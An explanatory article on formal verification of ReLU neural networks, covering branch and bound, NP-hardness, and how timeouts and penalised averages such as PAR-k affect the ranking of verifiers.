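# Time to verdict in neural network verification: how running time, timeouts and precision interact

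## What does a neural network verifier do, and why can it run out of time?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves over a whole set of inputs. A verifier, the program that does the proving, covers every input in the set, including the infinitely many between any two tests, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. In an early example, *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. The networks were small, with 300 hidden units each, but one proof about a single network took two days of computing. Other proofs took seconds, and a few attempts ran out of time.

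### Instances and verdicts

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP, whose rules include much of the field's working vocabulary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a property, a network and a time limit. The property consists of a condition that specifies the allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for every allowed input.

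One example is a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, where an image is a grid of 784 pixels with grey values between 0 and 1. The network computes ten scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. For one image of a 7 and a small number ε, say 0.02, the allowed inputs are all images in which every pixel lies within ε of its original value. These inputs form a box in 784 dimensions. The property to verify is that the score for 7 stays above the other nine throughout the box. This property is called local robustness, where "local" means that it covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

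A verifier can first reduce the ten scores to one number, which is easier to reason about. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) does this by adding layers to the end of the network. For the digit, these layers compute the score for 7 minus the highest other score. The property holds if the result is positive everywhere in the box, so the verifier only has to bound one output over that region.

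A run can end in one of two verdicts. "Holds" means that no allowed input breaks the property, and "violated" means that the verifier has found an input that does, called a counterexample. The tools print these verdicts as UNSAT and SAT respectively. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the specification files describe a counterexample, so UNSAT means that none exists. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no similarly quick check for a "holds" verdict.

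A run can also end without a verdict. In a timeout, the clock reaches the limit and the run stops. In an unknown, the verifier finishes early and reports that its method could not decide. (Programs also crash, with the same lack of result.)

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that some allowed input violates, and complete if it reaches a verdict on every instance, given enough time. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) also require a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, and they define completeness as producing a proof or a counterexample in a finite amount of time. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. A complete verifier may also be useless, because a finite running time can still be too long. PyRAT, a verifier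 from the French institute CEA-List, is complete for ReLU networks. Its developers write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it always reaches true or false "given enough time".

Both words apply most cleanly to a method that uses exact arithmetic, but real programs round their numbers. Katz and colleagues used double-precision arithmetic for speed and measured the accumulated rounding error at regular intervals, but stated that their safeguards did not guarantee soundness. Rounding also affects the other verdict. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network.

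### Interval bounds and unstable units

These networks consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound the output of such a network over a box of inputs. Suppose a unit computes z = 2a − 3b + 1, where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Then z has a minimum of −2, at a = 0 and b = 1, and a maximum of 3, at a = 1 and b = 0. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can apply it to these two endpoints to get the unit's output range, [0, 3]. It then uses that range as an input to the next layer, and continues until it has an interval for the network's output. The pass takes about as much computation as running the network a couple of times.

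The same pass sorts the units into three kinds. If the interval for z lies entirely above zero, the unit is active and outputs z. If it lies at or below zero, the unit is inactive and outputs 0. Either way, the unit is linear throughout the box. If the interval extends to both sides of zero, as [−2, 3] does, the unit is unstable, meaning it may be active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others. Unstable units make verification hard, because without them the network would be one linear function on the box, and a standard linear programming solver could decide the property exactly and quickly.

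Interval bounds are always valid but often loose, because the method treats each unit as if it could reach its extreme independently of the others. If the upper and lower bounds fall on either side of the property's threshold, a verifier that uses only interval arithmetic must return "unknown", which is why Boetius and colleagues class the method as incomplete. Tighter relaxations, which track some of the links between units, give narrower bounds, but each bound takes more computation.

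### Branch and bound

The usual cure for an inconclusive bound is to cut the problem in two and try again on each part. The parts are smaller, so their bounds are tighter. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe this scheme, branch and bound, as the basis of the leading complete verifiers, and Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier methods, Reluplex among them, are special cases of it. In outline:

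1. Put the whole input region on a list.
2. If the list is empty, stop and return "holds". Otherwise take one region off the list.
3. Compute bounds on the output over that region.
4. If the bounds prove the property there, discard the region and go back to step 2.
5. If the bounds show that the region breaks the property, or if some input tried within it does, stop and return "violated" with that input.
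6. Otherwise split the region in two, put both parts on the list, and go back to step 2.

If the verifier reaches its time limit before it has a verdict, the run is a timeout. It can return "violated" as soon as it finds one bad input, perhaps in the first region it checks, but it can return "holds" only when the list is empty, which means dealing with every region it has created.

A split can divide the range of an input, for instance into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, or it can divide on an unstable unit, with the unit active in one part and inactive in the other. The choice of what to split, called the splitting rule, greatly affects speed. Splitting on units also makes completeness easy to show. A network has finitely many units, so after enough splits no unstable ones remain, and linear programming settles each part exactly. The procedure therefore always ends, but N unstable units could produce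 2^N parts, so the bound on its running time is enormous for a large network.

### A worked example

As an example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, and its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The property to verify is that the output is at most 1.5. This property holds because the output equals the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1.

Interval arithmetic does not establish this immediately. The inputs to the two units, x and −x, both range over [−1, 1], so both units are unstable and each has an output in [0, 1]. The upper bound on the sum is therefore 2, which is above the threshold. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals do not record that both inputs depend on the same x.

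The verifier then splits the range on the sign of x. When x lies in [0, 1], the first unit outputs at most 1. The second unit's input lies in [−1, 0], so it is inactive and outputs 0, and the upper bound is 1. When x lies in [−1, 0], the two units swap roles and the bound is the same. Both halves satisfy the property, so the list is empty and the verifier returns "holds" after three bound computations, one for the whole range and one for each half.

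The number of bound computations can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose the network has n inputs, x₁ to xₙ, each between −1 and 1, and sums the same expression, ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), over all of them. The property is now that the output is at most n + 0.5, which holds because the true maximum is n. But the first interval bound is 2n, and each split on the sign of one input lowers it by exactly 1. After k splits the bound is 2n − k, which is below n + 0.5 only when k = n. The verifier must therefore split on all n inputs along every branch. The regions form a complete binary tree with 2^n leaves, which requires 2^(n+1) − 1 bound computations.

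At one millisecond per computation, n = 10 takes two seconds, n = 20 takes about 35 minutes and n = 30 takes about 25 days. Raising the time limit therefore only slightly increases the largest n for which the verifier can reach a verdict. That n is 16 with a limit of 3.6 minutes, one of the values that Ladner and colleagues give as an illustration, and 20 with a limit of one hour.

A proof that uses boxes and interval bounds needs at least 2^n boxes, wherever the cuts are placed. The output is n at each of the input region's 2^n corners. A box that contains two corners spans the full range from −1 to 1 in at least one input. That input adds 2 to the interval bound and every other input adds at least 1, so the bound is at least n + 1 and the proof fails for that box. Each box in a finished proof can therefore contain at most one corner.

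The threshold in the property affects the amount of work as much as the network does. For the network with 20 inputs, whose true maximum is 20, the work needed to reach "holds" varies with the threshold as follows.

| Property: output at most | Splits needed on every branch | Bound computations | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 10 | 2,047 | 2 seconds |
| 25 | 15 | 65,535 | 66 seconds |
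| 20.5 | 20 | 2,097,151 | 35 minutes |

Lowering the threshold again, to 19.5, makes the property false. A verifier that tries the input with every xᵢ equal to 1 gets an output of 20 and can return "violated" immediately. The slow instances in this family are those where the property holds by a small margin.

### NP-completeness

For this particular family, a somewhat tighter relaxation than interval arithmetic proves the bound n without a single split. For ReLU networks in general, there is almost certainly no algorithm that is always fast. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a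 polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield one for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, although the question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

The proof translates instances of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into networks. The puzzle asks whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a given set is true, where a clause is a condition like "A or B or not C". A network accepts any real number between 0 and 1, but the puzzle allows only 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added a pair of ReLU units per variable to rule out the numbers in between. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) pointed out that the pair in the original proof lets every number between 0 and 1 through. The paper's corrected pair is ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), which is the pair from the worked example moved half a unit to the right.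 For x between 0 and 1, this sum reaches its maximum, 1/2, only at 0 and 1.

They then built a network with a single hidden layer that adds up these pairs for n variables and subtracts one unit per clause. Each clause's unit outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's output can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so the property "the output stays below n/2" is violated exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide such properties quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

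Sälzer and Lange also showed that the difficulty lies in determining which ReLU units are active. Once those are known, the rest is linear programming, so a network with a fixed number of ReLU units can be verified in polynomial time. The same reasoning applies to unstable units. If 290 of 300 units are stable over the region, at most 2^10 = 1,024 linear programs remain.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification stays NP-complete even for networks with one input and four units per layer, provided the number of layers can grow. With one unit per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that accepting a rough answer does not help in the worst case either, because approximating a network's maximum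 output within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

NP-completeness describes how the worst running time grows over an infinite family of instances, so it implies little about any single one. Unless P equals NP, every sound and complete verifier needs more than polynomial time on some instances, but NP-completeness does not identify them or set a minimum time for any one network and property. For example, intervals need an exponential number of steps on the sum of absolute values above, which a person can handle with one line of algebra. A small change to that network removes the shortcut. Suppose the inputs are the points of a graph, each ranges over [0, 1], and the network adds up ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) over all pairs connected by an edge. For a triangle, each of the three terms can reach 1 on its own, yet their sum never exceeds 2. Soltanalian (2026) notes in *Random Parameter Noise Does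 Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that for a general graph the maximum is the answer to Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

Verification can be hard even when a network's weights don't line up perfectly. Soltanalian considered networks with a small amount of random noise added to every weight and proved that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy version of every network. The theorem concerns networks that an adversary picks before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard.

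The difficulty of these questions has to be measured by experiment, and Katz and colleagues recorded widely varying times on the aircraft networks. They gave Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each. It answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. From its logs, they found that it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting and never finished when it could not. Reluplex answered all eight in between 2 and 93 seconds. On a harder property, tested on 45 networks of identical size, Reluplex proved 41 cases with about 1.5 million splits in total and timed out on four. The search stayed far below the worst case of 2^300 parts, since the deepest chain of splits averaged 47 and splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the rest.

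Running times for local robustness queries vary just as widely within a single network. Around one input point, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, in 22 minutes for 0.05 and in four hours for 0.1. This increase is consistent with a larger box generally leaving more units unstable. But around another point, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a counterexample at radius 0.05 and ten minutes to prove that none exists at 0.025.

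## Why is a verifier judged by the time it takes to reach a verdict?

Running time is the obvious measure for comparing sound and complete verifiers, because any two of them agree on every instance if allowed to finish. That agreement means they cannot be ranked by accuracy, the share of test cases a program gets right, which is how researchers usually compare programs such as image classifiers. Worst-case theory does not separate them either, because every known complete method takes exponential time on some instances. Bunel and colleagues concluded from the NP-completeness result that a meaningful comparison has to be experimental.

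### Counting the instances settled within a time limit

In practice, users set a time limit. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that complete verifiers then "behave like incomplete verifiers", because they settle only some of the instances. With a complete verifier, though, users can settle more instances by raising the limit.

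In theory, a complete verifier settles every instance if left running, but complete verifiers differ greatly in which instances they settle before they run out of resources. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran five of them on ordinary processors, using 2,500 robustness instances from ReLU networks that classify MNIST digits. Of these instances, 1,913 were settled by at least one verifier, but only 42 by all five. Three complete verifiers that use graphics processors (GPUs) were run on the same number of instances, of which 2,308 were settled by at least one and 948 by all three.

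Incomplete verifiers often finish within seconds, but they return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time as hard to achieve together, so developers usually give one up, in this case completeness. An unknown after two seconds leaves the instance open, as does a timeout after twenty minutes. Since imprecision and slowness both reduce the number of instances settled, researchers can compare complete and incomplete verifiers by counting the instances each has settled by time t.

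Suppose, for example, that two verifiers attempt the same 100 instances:

| Time limit per instance | Settled by an incomplete verifier | Settled by a complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60 | 35 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 60 |
| 20 minutes | 60 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 100 |

The incomplete verifier is the better choice when the time limit is a few seconds, and the complete one is better when the limit is over a minute. The count therefore cannot be used to pick an overall winner until the limit is fixed.

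Ladner and colleagues report a similar comparison from VNN-COMP 2026. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property with incomplete bounds, without splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound to bounds of the same family. In the main track, SuperSimple settled 1,551 instances and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. Most of the gap was in "holds" verdicts, where SuperSimple had 544 and α,β-CROWN had 1,982. On violated properties, where a search for counterexamples is often enough, SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. Imprecision does not explain the whole difference, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the results list it on 17 benchmarks against the winner's 24.

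A complete verifier can also time out on an input that an incomplete one can prove robust. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on 372 images that an earlier incomplete verifier had already proved robust. The incomplete verifier's developers had trained that network to suit their method, but the complete verifier still proved more images robust on it overall.

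Comparing verifiers by time only makes sense if they are sound, because a program that guesses can be faster than any sound verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a test of software verifiers with a 900-second limit. Nearly all the wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread much more evenly over the allowed time.

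### How the practice began

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, Gurobi and four SMT solvers on eight questions. SMT solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Two of them answered none of the questions, and the other two answered two each. MathSat, one of the two that answered any, took 34 minutes for its first answer and 2.7 hours for its second.

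The results for the aircraft networks include a total running time for each property. For the property with 41 proofs and four timeouts, the proofs took 394,517 seconds, an average of about 2.7 hours per network. The timeouts are listed separately, with no time given. This presentation was honest, but it left open how to combine the timeouts with the total.

Comparisons between papers were less reliable. Tjeng and colleagues found that their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, but they took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the ratio may partly reflect different computers.

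Bunel and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by running every method under one protocol. Each method ran on one core of the same type of processor, with 20 gigabytes of memory and a limit of two hours per property, or one hour on the two largest collections. They measured the time until the method proved or disproved the property, and gave no credit for an invalid counterexample. They plotted the share of properties each method settled within each time budget up to the limit.

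On 188 properties of the aircraft networks, Reluplex settled 79% within two hours. The best of the new methods, BaBSB, settled 98% within one hour and reached 79% in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took. The paper acknowledges one flaw in the comparison, which is that Reluplex kept its original linear programming solver while the new methods used Gurobi, which may be faster. The choice of instances also mattered. On 500 properties of a small collision-prediction network, most methods finished everything in about ten seconds, so the plot hardly distinguished them.

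Later papers reported similar figures. *Fast and Complete* (2020), for example, gives each verifier's average time, number of branches and share of runs that timed out, and plots the share solved against running time. The annual competition ran many tools on hardware of equal cost, and Ladner and colleagues state its goal as a comparison "in terms of scalability and speed". Outside the competition, König found in 2025 that the field still had no commonly agreed protocol, and that several methods were claimed to be the best although no one had compared them directly.

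### Who needs fast verdicts

Much of the demand for speed comes from people who need thousands of verdicts. To measure how robust a classifier is, researchers verify one instance for every image in a test set, which for MNIST means 10,000. On one of their networks, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image, or about ten hours for the full set on eight processors. They reached a verdict on every image, so they could state the exact share that was robust.

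Verifiers often cannot reach a verdict on larger networks in the time available. Ladner and colleagues describe an experiment that ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six recent networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 instances, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

Timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is better. Two of the six networks classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and differ mainly in width. The narrower one has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, which is the share of images that it classifies correctly and that the verifier proved robust. The verifier timed out on a further 6.6%. The wider network has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with timeouts on 14.3%. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3%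 and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network could be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy, and only a faster verifier or a longer time limit can settle the question.

Explaining a network's decision on a single image can require hundreds of verdicts. A verified explanation is a set of pixels such that, as long as they keep their values, no small change to the other pixels can alter the classification. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a simple method that starts with every pixel in the set and tries to remove them one by one. Each time, it calls a verifier to check whether the remaining pixels are still sufficient, and puts the pixel back if they are not. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with a limit of 60 seconds per call, one explanation could take up to 13 hours.

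In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report that computing such explanations with that limit took from about 45 minutes per image for a small MNIST network to over seven hours for a larger CIFAR-10 network. The timeouts also made the explanations worse, because a pixel has to stay in the explanation if the verifier cannot show in time that it is unnecessary. For the small MNIST network, the average explanation contained 248 pixels, all kept because of timeouts. Replacing the complete verifier with a fast incomplete one has a similar effect, as the explanations remain valid but may be larger than necessary (*VeriX*, 2022).

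Researchers who study the inner workings of networks face the same constraint. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a verifier to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, and limits each query to 45 seconds. Its robustness statistics exclude the cases that timed out, which made up about 1% of the main results on MNIST and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task.

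Some people object to long runs even for a single verdict. The team behind CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, proposed a competition benchmark to encourage speed. They explained that verifying one instance can take several days, which is "often hard to justify, particularly in safety-critical scenarios". The benchmark has 180 instances and a total budget of 1.5 hours, an average of 30 seconds each.

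### Other ways to rank verifiers

Researchers could compare the tightness of the bounds instead. Tightness depends much less on the computer or the quality of the code, and it reflects progress that a count of verdicts doesn't measure. For the 20-input network in the worked example, where the output had to stay below 20.5, upper bounds of 21 and 40 both lead to "unknown", although 21 is much closer to a proof.

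But computing tighter bounds can take more time than it saves. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier computes quick interval bounds first, and uses slower linear programming only for units that might still turn out to be stable. When they used linear programming throughout, the search explored the same number of subproblems, but the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds. A ranking by tightness would place the slower version level with the faster one or ahead of it. Bunel and colleagues designed one of their methods to use looser bounds on large networks because they are quicker to compute, and found that the extra splitting was often worth it.

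Another option is to judge a verifier by the largest radius within which it can prove an image robust. This avoids an arbitrary choice of test radius ε, which can decide the outcome of a comparison. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best incomplete verifier could prove less than half of the true radius. If an image is robust up to 0.1, a verifier might prove it robust only up to 0.05. It would then succeed on that image in a test at ε = 0.04 and fail in one at 0.07.

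For complete verifiers, however, the radius has the same weakness as accuracy. Reluplex and the verifier from Tjeng and colleagues both find the exact radius if they run to the end, so they get the same result despite their very different speeds. Finding the radius also takes several verdicts. Katz and colleagues suggest a binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each call to the verifier. Narrowing a range of 0.1 to 0.001 takes seven calls, so a slow verifier also makes this measurement slow.

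A third possibility is to favor verifiers that write out a proof another program can check. Without such a proof, anyone relying on a "holds" verdict has to trust the verifier's code. A slow tool that produces proofs would then rank above a fast one that does not. Katz and colleagues listed such proofs as future work in 2017, and they remain a longer-term goal for the competition.

The best argument against judging verifiers by speed comes from one-off safety certification. The aircraft networks were candidates to replace a lookup table of over two gigabytes, and an earlier certification method had involved 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues' finished runs on all ten properties took about ten days of computing in total, which is short for a system that may fly for years. The CORA team's remark about safety-critical work is therefore debatable, because a long wait is also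 easiest to defend there.

A certifier might prefer a verifier that settles every property but takes a week on each to one that settles most of them in a minute. The competition would rank the faster one higher, because it now allows 116 seconds for each instance on the aircraft networks and the slower one would score nothing. A one-week limit would reverse the ranking, but running all 186 instances one after another could then take three and a half years.

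Certification may also need more than one round of verification. On one of the aircraft networks, Reluplex spent 11 hours finding an input for which the advice was inconsistent with the original table. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address the problem. Retraining changes the weights, and a proof about the old network does not automatically apply to the new one, so the verifier may have to run again after every correction.

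## How are runs that hit the time limit counted?

Any comparison of running times has to include runs that did not finish. When a verifier reaches a limit of 1,800 seconds without a verdict, the full run might have taken 1,801 seconds or several centuries. Statisticians call such a running time right-censored because they know only a lower bound on it. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial measuring survival time ends while some patients are still alive.

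*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example in which unfinished runs make it impossible to tell which of two programs has the lower average running time. Program A solves 99 of 100 problems in one second each, then works on the last for ten days without solving it. Program B spends ten days on every problem and solves none. Most people would prefer A, but B could still have the lower average if it needed only slightly more than ten days per problem and A needed a hundred years for its last one.

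Researchers choose a convention for counting runs that are stopped at the time limit. *Run2Survive* (2020), a paper on predicting the fastest solver for a given problem, tests its baseline methods under three conventions: leaving these runs out, counting them as taking the full time limit, and counting them as taking ten times the limit.

### Averages over solved instances

Some papers leave out runs that hit the time limit and report the mean time over solved instances. Davis and colleagues did this in July 2026, and *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) did so in November. Each verifier's mean then covers only the instances it solved, and a stronger verifier usually solves more of the hard ones.

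Deng and colleagues verify that changing a few pixels of an image, by any amount, cannot alter its classification. On one small MNIST network, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image, their verifier and the strongest earlier one got these results:

| Pixels that may change | Images to verify | Earlier verifier: proved | Earlier verifier: mean time | FocusBranch: proved | FocusBranch: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
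| 4 | 85 | 78 | 109 s | 85 | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 73 | 37 | 91 s | 70 | 5.4 s |
| 6 | 61 | 19 | 33 s | 49 | 53.5 s |

As the task gets harder from the top row to the bottom, the earlier verifier proved far fewer images robust. Yet its mean time fell by more than two thirds, because the slow cases timed out and the average excludes timeouts. At six pixels its mean is lower than that of FocusBranch, which proved more than twice as many images robust. Deng and colleagues do refer readers to image-by-image plots for a direct comparison.

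The same selection effect can reverse the apparent result of an experiment. Davis and colleagues gave Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, a new splitting rule that tries out candidate splits before choosing one. They tested it on 120 instances from NN4Sys, a collection of networks used in computer systems, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. With one of its existing rules, Marabou solved 82 instances, averaging 149.9 seconds per solved instance. With the new rule added, it solved 94, averaging 238.1 seconds. Judged by the averages alone, the new rule made Marabou 59% slower, even though it solved 12 more instances.

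The solved runs total 12,292 seconds with the existing rule and 22,381 seconds with the new one. If the 94 instances include the original 82, and Marabou solved those at exactly the old speed, then the 12 extra instances averaged 841 seconds, well within the limit. In that case, the higher average comes entirely from solving more instances.

We can infer very little from the averages about speed on the original 82 instances. If the extra instances each took nearly 1,800 seconds, the new rule averaged only about 10 seconds on the others, making it about 16 times faster on them. If the extra instances took almost no time, the new rule was 82% slower on the others.

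Averaging only over instances that both verifiers solved removes the selection effect. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) does this when comparing the depth of two search trees on one of the aircraft properties, because the tree from a timed-out run is incomplete. But such an average does not reflect that one verifier solved more instances than the other. On NN4Sys it would discard at least 12 of the new rule's successes, which are the main evidence for the rule.

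When several verifiers are compared, there may be no instance that all of them solved. Together, the five CPU-based verifiers that König tested solved 972 of 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances, but none of these was solved by all five.

### Penalised averages

SAT solvers are programs that look for values that make a logical formula true, and researchers in that field often compare them by penalised average running time, or PAR-k. An unsolved run enters the average as k times the limit. If a program solves s instances in times t₁ to tₛ and leaves u unsolved under a limit of T seconds, then

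PAR-k = (t₁ + … + tₛ + k × T × u) / (s + u).

PAR-1 counts a timed-out run as if it had reached a verdict exactly at the limit. PAR-2 counts it as twice the limit, and Graham and colleagues note that the 2021 SAT Competition used this measure. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) describes PAR-10 as one of the most common measures in research on choosing a solver for each problem.

For NN4Sys, the existing rule left 38 instances unsolved, so its PAR-2 is (12,292 + 38 × 3,600) / 120, or about 1,242 seconds. The new rule left 26 unsolved, so its PAR-2 is (22,381 + 26 × 3,600) / 120, or about 967 seconds. On the same runs, the new rule is 22% faster by PAR-2 but 59% slower by mean time over solved instances.

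| Measure on NN4Sys | Existing rule | New rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over solved instances | 149.9 s | 238.1 s | +59% |
| PAR-1 | 672 s | 577 s | −14% |
| PAR-2 | 1,242 s | 967 s | −22% |
| PAR-10 | 5,802 s | 4,087 s | −30% |

As k grows, the unsolved instances dominate the sum, so the change approaches the 32% fall in their number, from 38 to 26.

The choice of k rarely changes the ranking when one program solves far more problems than the others. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) checks this for three methods that solved 89, 175 and 213 of 240 problems in a different field. Their order is the same under PAR-1, PAR-2 and PAR-10, although the ratio of the worst score to the best rises from 3.6 under PAR-1 to 5.3 under PAR-10.

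When two methods have similar scores, the choice of k can change which one ranks first. Davis and colleagues also ran Marabou on 500 instances from an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units. The existing rule solved 298 in an average of 72.5 seconds, and the new one solved 295 in an average of 52.2 seconds. The new rule does slightly better on PAR-1, at 769 seconds against 770, but the existing rule does better on PAR-2, at 1,498 against 1,507. The order changes at a k of about 1.15. Both gaps are below 1%, so it makes more sense to call the result a draw.

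Graham and colleagues call the penalty factor arbitrary, but their theory gives a way to interpret it. They prove from six axioms about consistent preferences that choosing between programs amounts to giving each run a value and comparing the averages. An immediate answer has value 1 and a timeout has value 0. An answer after t seconds has value p if the user is indifferent between that answer and a gamble that gives an immediate answer with probability p and a timeout otherwise.

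On this scale, PAR-k gives an answer that arrives after t seconds a value of 1 − t/(kT). An answer just before the limit is worth almost nothing under PAR-1, half as much as an immediate one under PAR-2, and nine tenths as much under PAR-10. Counting solved instances gives every answer within the limit the same value. This suits an engineer who runs a verifier overnight and reads the results in the morning, but it is much less suitable for someone who needs hundreds of verdicts for one explanation, because each delay adds to the total.

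PAR-k also depends on the time limit, and raising the limit can lower the score. Suppose a program needs 110 seconds for its only instance. Its PAR-2 is 200 seconds under a limit of 100 seconds, but 110 seconds under a limit of 120. The score almost halves even though the same program runs for longer. Graham and colleagues point out that this can happen for any k above 1, so two PAR-2 scores are comparable only if they come from the same limit and the same instances.

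Average running time also depends on which unsolved instances are included. König counts each unsolved run as 3,600 seconds, the time limit, as in PAR-1, but averages only over instances that at least one verifier solved. Of 2,500 MNIST instances, at least one verifier solved 1,913, and the verifier VeriNet solved 1,799. König reports an average of 263 seconds for VeriNet. These figures imply that the same runs average about 52 seconds over the instances VeriNet solved, and about 1,050 seconds over all 2,500 instances under PAR-1.

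### Runs that end early without a verdict

Some runs stop well before the limit because the method is inconclusive or the program cannot process the network. Most scoring systems treat these runs like timeouts. For instance, *AutoSAT* (2024) defines PAR-2 to count any failure to return a result as twice the time limit, and VNN-COMP awards no points for a timeout, an "unknown" result or an error.

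Timeouts can take far more computing time than early "unknown" results. Suppose a verifier leaves 40 instances open under a limit of 1,800 seconds. If all 40 time out, they take 20 hours of computing. If the verifier returns "unknown" after two seconds on each, they take 80 seconds, and the user can spend the remaining time on a second verifier. PAR-2 is the same in both cases, so stopping hopeless runs early saves computing time but doesn't improve the verifier's score.

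In the tests of software verifiers in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, more than half of the inconclusive results came close to the 900-second limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds. According to the paper, these early failures occur because many of the verifiers reject a large number of the instances.

König's results include a similar case. The verifier Neurify solved 871 of the MNIST instances, taking about 7 seconds on average for each. Its overall average is 1,964 seconds, nearly all of which comes from unsolved instances entered at 3,600 seconds each. König found that most of the unsolved instances came from networks whose input format Neurify does not accept. The overall average therefore mainly measures compatibility, which matters only to users with such networks.

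Early unknowns are treated harshly for a good reason. If they entered the average at their actual running time, a program that immediately printed "unknown" for every instance would have the best score. The alternative is to report both the number of instances solved and the total computing time, and let users weigh them.

### Cactus plots and survival curves

A cactus plot shows how many instances a tool solves within any given time, which a single average does not. To draw one, researchers sort the running times of the solved instances from shortest to longest and plot each time against its position in that order. If the 50th-shortest run took 12 seconds, the curve passes through the point for 50 instances and 12 seconds. Researchers don't have to make up a running time for runs that time out, because the curve ends at the number of instances solved within the limit.

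Some papers put the number of instances on the horizontal axis, so a lower curve is better, and others put time there, so a higher curve is better. *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses the first layout to compare its verifier with four others. The test had 300 MNIST instances, from 50 images, three networks and two radii, and each verifier ran on a single processor core. Within 300 seconds, PEREGRINN proved 206 properties, nnenum 172, Venus 159, Neurify 149 and Marabou 125.

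At very short limits, however, Neurify was well ahead of the others. It then levelled off and never solved more than 150 instances, while PEREGRINN kept solving more as the limit rose. Neurify is therefore the better choice with a second per instance, and PEREGRINN with five minutes. Marabou was last at every limit, the only one of the five whose rank did not change.

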